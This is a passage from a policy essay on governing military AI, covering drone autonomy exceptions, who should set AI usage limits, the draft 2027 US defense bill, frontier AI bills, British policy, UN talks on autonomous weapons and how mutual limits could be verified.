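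The official should therefore refuse the general request. If the trials go well, the official can grant the command a 60-day exception for drones that have lost their link, limited to an area without civilians and a short list of vehicles. The department's directive on autonomous weapons already provides a review for this, so the command may only need a faster review. In an invasion, forgoing 20 attacks a month could mean losing a town, and an official might accept a higher error rate, so it would be wise to run the trials before then.

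The two requests get different answers because they raise different doubts. The supplier doubted who the security team was, and an identity check settles most of that. Everyone knows who the command is, but the supplier doubts what the drone will see, and no check on the user helps with that. The drone's mistake is also complete before anyone sees it, whereas an analyst can discard a bad answer before acting on it.

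### Who should set the limits

Somebody has to decide which constraints exist in the first place. In the United States suppliers, the executive and Congress have all tried to.

Suppliers know their models best. Anthropic had built and tested Claude, so it could say that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A company can also rewrite its usage policy in a week when a new model behaves differently, and its contracts can cover uses the law hasn't caught up with, as Dario Amodei argued about surveillance. Like any other manufacturer, a company that thinks its product is unsafe for some job has a decent claim to refuse to sell it for that job.

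The objection to this is that it gives a private company a veto. Voters didn't elect Amodei and can't remove him. A supplier's judgment may also follow its interests. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) calls the draft much weaker than a rival bill already in Congress and says it would arguably make blocking a dangerous model harder than it is today. This is one critic's reading, but it is awkward for a company that asks people to trust the limits it sets.

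Contracts also have gaps. Rosen argues that contracts can't replace proper governance, and notes that OpenAI and the department negotiated their contract quickly, behind closed doors and without congressional oversight. Neither company's terms prohibit mass surveillance of foreigners, which worries American allies.

The executive can set limits by directive. It has the secret intelligence, knows what its forces need, and answers to an elected president. It can also match a rule to a weapon in more detail than a legislature would attempt. But the people who write the directive also want the weapon, and they can waive their own rules when those rules become inconvenient. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". Rosen observes that updating a directive usually takes a long policy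 process, so the executive's advantage in speed is smaller than it looks.

A statute binds the department and its suppliers, it survives a change of president, and Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive it. Congress also debates in public, so people on both sides can see the reasons.

Critics usually complain that the law lags behind the technology. A definition of "autonomous weapon" that lawmakers write this year may fit badly in three years, and a bad definition can block a useful defence or miss a dangerous system. This is a good argument against putting technical details in a statute but a weaker one against statutes in general, because Congress passes a defence bill nearly every year and could correct its mistakes there.

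It is probably best to divide these decisions among Congress, the executive and suppliers. Congress should decide questions that depend more on values than on engineering, such as whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans and whether a machine may start a nuclear war. Within those limits, the executive can set acceptable error rates and test requirements, and review them often. Suppliers should say what their models can't reliably do and, if necessary, refuse to sell them for those uses. Suppliers' contracts would matter much less if the law already covered the two issues Anthropic and the department fought over.

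### The US defence bill for 2027

On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, which includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules in detail. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Defense Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, but it also wanted conditions.

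The bill keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but sets out its requirements in more detail. Operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and stop it. The system must have fail-safes that allow manual control and keep records of how it selected targets. The bill would turn the department's existing review of autonomous weapons into law and add criteria for testing. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which would help officials answer the fifth question, on extra failures. It would flatly prohibit AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed banning AI from choosing nuclear targets, but the bill does not do so.

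The committee's text mostly follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. It also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly aimed to keep humans in authority over lethal force. The committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic proposals.

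Nobody can supervise or stop a drone once jamming has cut its link, so a strict reading of the rule on supervision would forbid the limited exception in the example above, which the directive allows after review. Congress may not have intended this. A clause for systems that lose contact, with limits on area and time, would fix the problem.

The committee also wants the department's operational test office to check that these systems work against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passes the rules and accepts the cut, testing will become the bottleneck that supporters of fewer constraints complain about.

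The bill's progress has had little to do with AI. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, and a week earlier Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version for the same reason. House Republicans also arranged to attach a disputed bill on voter identification. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the committee's draft. A week later, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include robust guardrails in the final text.

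The arguments continued in November, when Democrats tried to remove a measure on weapons technology shared with Israel (Ioanes, 2026, *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill*). A separate bipartisan Senate bill would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). So the annual defense bill gives Congress a regular chance to update the law, but a dispute about something else can hold up the update.

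### Three bills on frontier AI

Congress also has three serious proposals to regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared them on 4 December in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Bill | Main sponsor | Who tests | What is distinctive |
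|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Rep. Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |

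People who fear losing the race to China should worry more about the SAFE AI Act than about approval before release, which mostly delays products. The Act would also have models tested before a company uses them internally and let the regulator cap the growth of capabilities, so it could slow development itself. A cap is much easier to defend if China has one too.

The bill also shows how slow a statute can be. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. The White House task force on superintelligence has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The executive can evidently act in weeks, but the next president could cancel the requirement just as quickly.

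The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer, Rep. Celeste Maloy. Democrats take control of Congress in January. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

### British policy

Britain faces the argument from a weaker position because it depends heavily on models that American companies train. Cole and Wilkinson describe a new government that is spending quickly, with more than $6.6 billion for autonomous systems by 2030. On 24 August Prime Minister Andy Burnham signed an agreement that made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. In September he announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy.

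Some British policymakers worry that the United States could switch off systems they rely on, and the dispute over Claude made this less hypothetical. Rosen notes that Anthropic's models reach the British defence ministry mainly through the American software company Palantir, so a US government decision about one supplier could force changes in Britain. Britain may also receive models with changed constraints, either because the United States made a supplier remove a safeguard or because the supplier added a refusal.

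Cole and Wilkinson want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use AI. Testing is a sensible place to start for a country that buys most of its models, because it can test them without the supplier's permission. The Ukrainian data could help, because footage of real jamming, wrecks and decoys is much better test material than anything a British range could stage.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

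A treaty that binds adversaries to the same constraint could, at least on paper, remove this argument for lifting it. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular weapons, met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Before the meeting, the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for binding rules, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). He wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and systems that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control.

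Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that the talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep working on rules for two more years, which left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure. All 128 parties have to agree, so any one of them can stop a deal (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

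An American official can truthfully say that Russia has accepted no binding limit on autonomous weapons. But the United States also opposed such a limit, so it can't blame the lack of a treaty only on its adversaries. This weakens one common form of the argument for less constrained AI. The official could answer that a treaty Russia would break is worse than none, but that depends on whether anyone could catch Russia breaking it.

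Some observers and former military officials suggest negotiating outside the consensus system, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. A willing majority could then agree on strong rules quickly. The treaty would probably lack the countries that build most of the weapons, and members with a dangerous neighbour that never accepted the rules might leave, as Finland decided to do with the landmine treaty. The treaty could still help by settling definitions and making some exports and uses more embarrassing.

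### Which mutual limits can be verified

Whether a government complies with a limit depends partly on how likely it is to be caught breaking it. If a country gains 1 unit of advantage by cheating and loses 5 if caught, cheating benefits it on average whenever the chance of detection is below 20 percent. Satellites raise that chance well above 20 percent for missile silos, but not for a drone's software.

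How quickly a force can change its weapons matters as much as whether inspectors can see the change. A missile field takes years to build, so an inspector who sees none today can be fairly confident that there will be none next month. But a force could switch its drones from human approval to full autonomy with an overnight software update, so even a perfect inspection could not establish that the drones would still need human approval the next day.

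Limits on training the largest models fall in between. Outsiders can find the data centres because they are enormous, use as much electricity as a city and take months or years to build. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the computers inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Governments could also count the specialised chips, but these are hard to track. Hashim and colleagues report that in early December members of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, about the diversion of its chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. If the seller can lose track of its own chips, a foreign inspector will struggle to count them. A limit on computing power also gets weaker as developers learn to train equally good models with less of it.

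Rules about published models are easy to check, but checking rules about a secret military model is nearly impossible without access that no army would grant.

Records might help a little with human approval. A force could log each attack, including who authorised it, and immediately give the other side a short mathematical fingerprint of the log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the attack. If there is a dispute later, the force opens the log, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it. This doesn't prove that the force recorded the attack truthfully or logged every attack. It would be most useful for investigating an incident in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid a war. The Senate committee's rule on keeping target records would produce much of the necessary data.

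A few limits need little verification because each side would want to keep them anyway. Human control over nuclear launch is the best example. The November pledge by Trump and Xi to keep humans involved in military decisions is partly such a limit, because it is believable for decisions that could start a major war but much less believable for a drone's decision to attack a truck.

A government can accept a limit it can't verify and still prepare for a rival that cheats. For example, it can build and test an autonomous mode for its drones, then leave it switched off. That protects the government against a surprise, but its rival can't tell whether the mode is off and may prepare in the same way.
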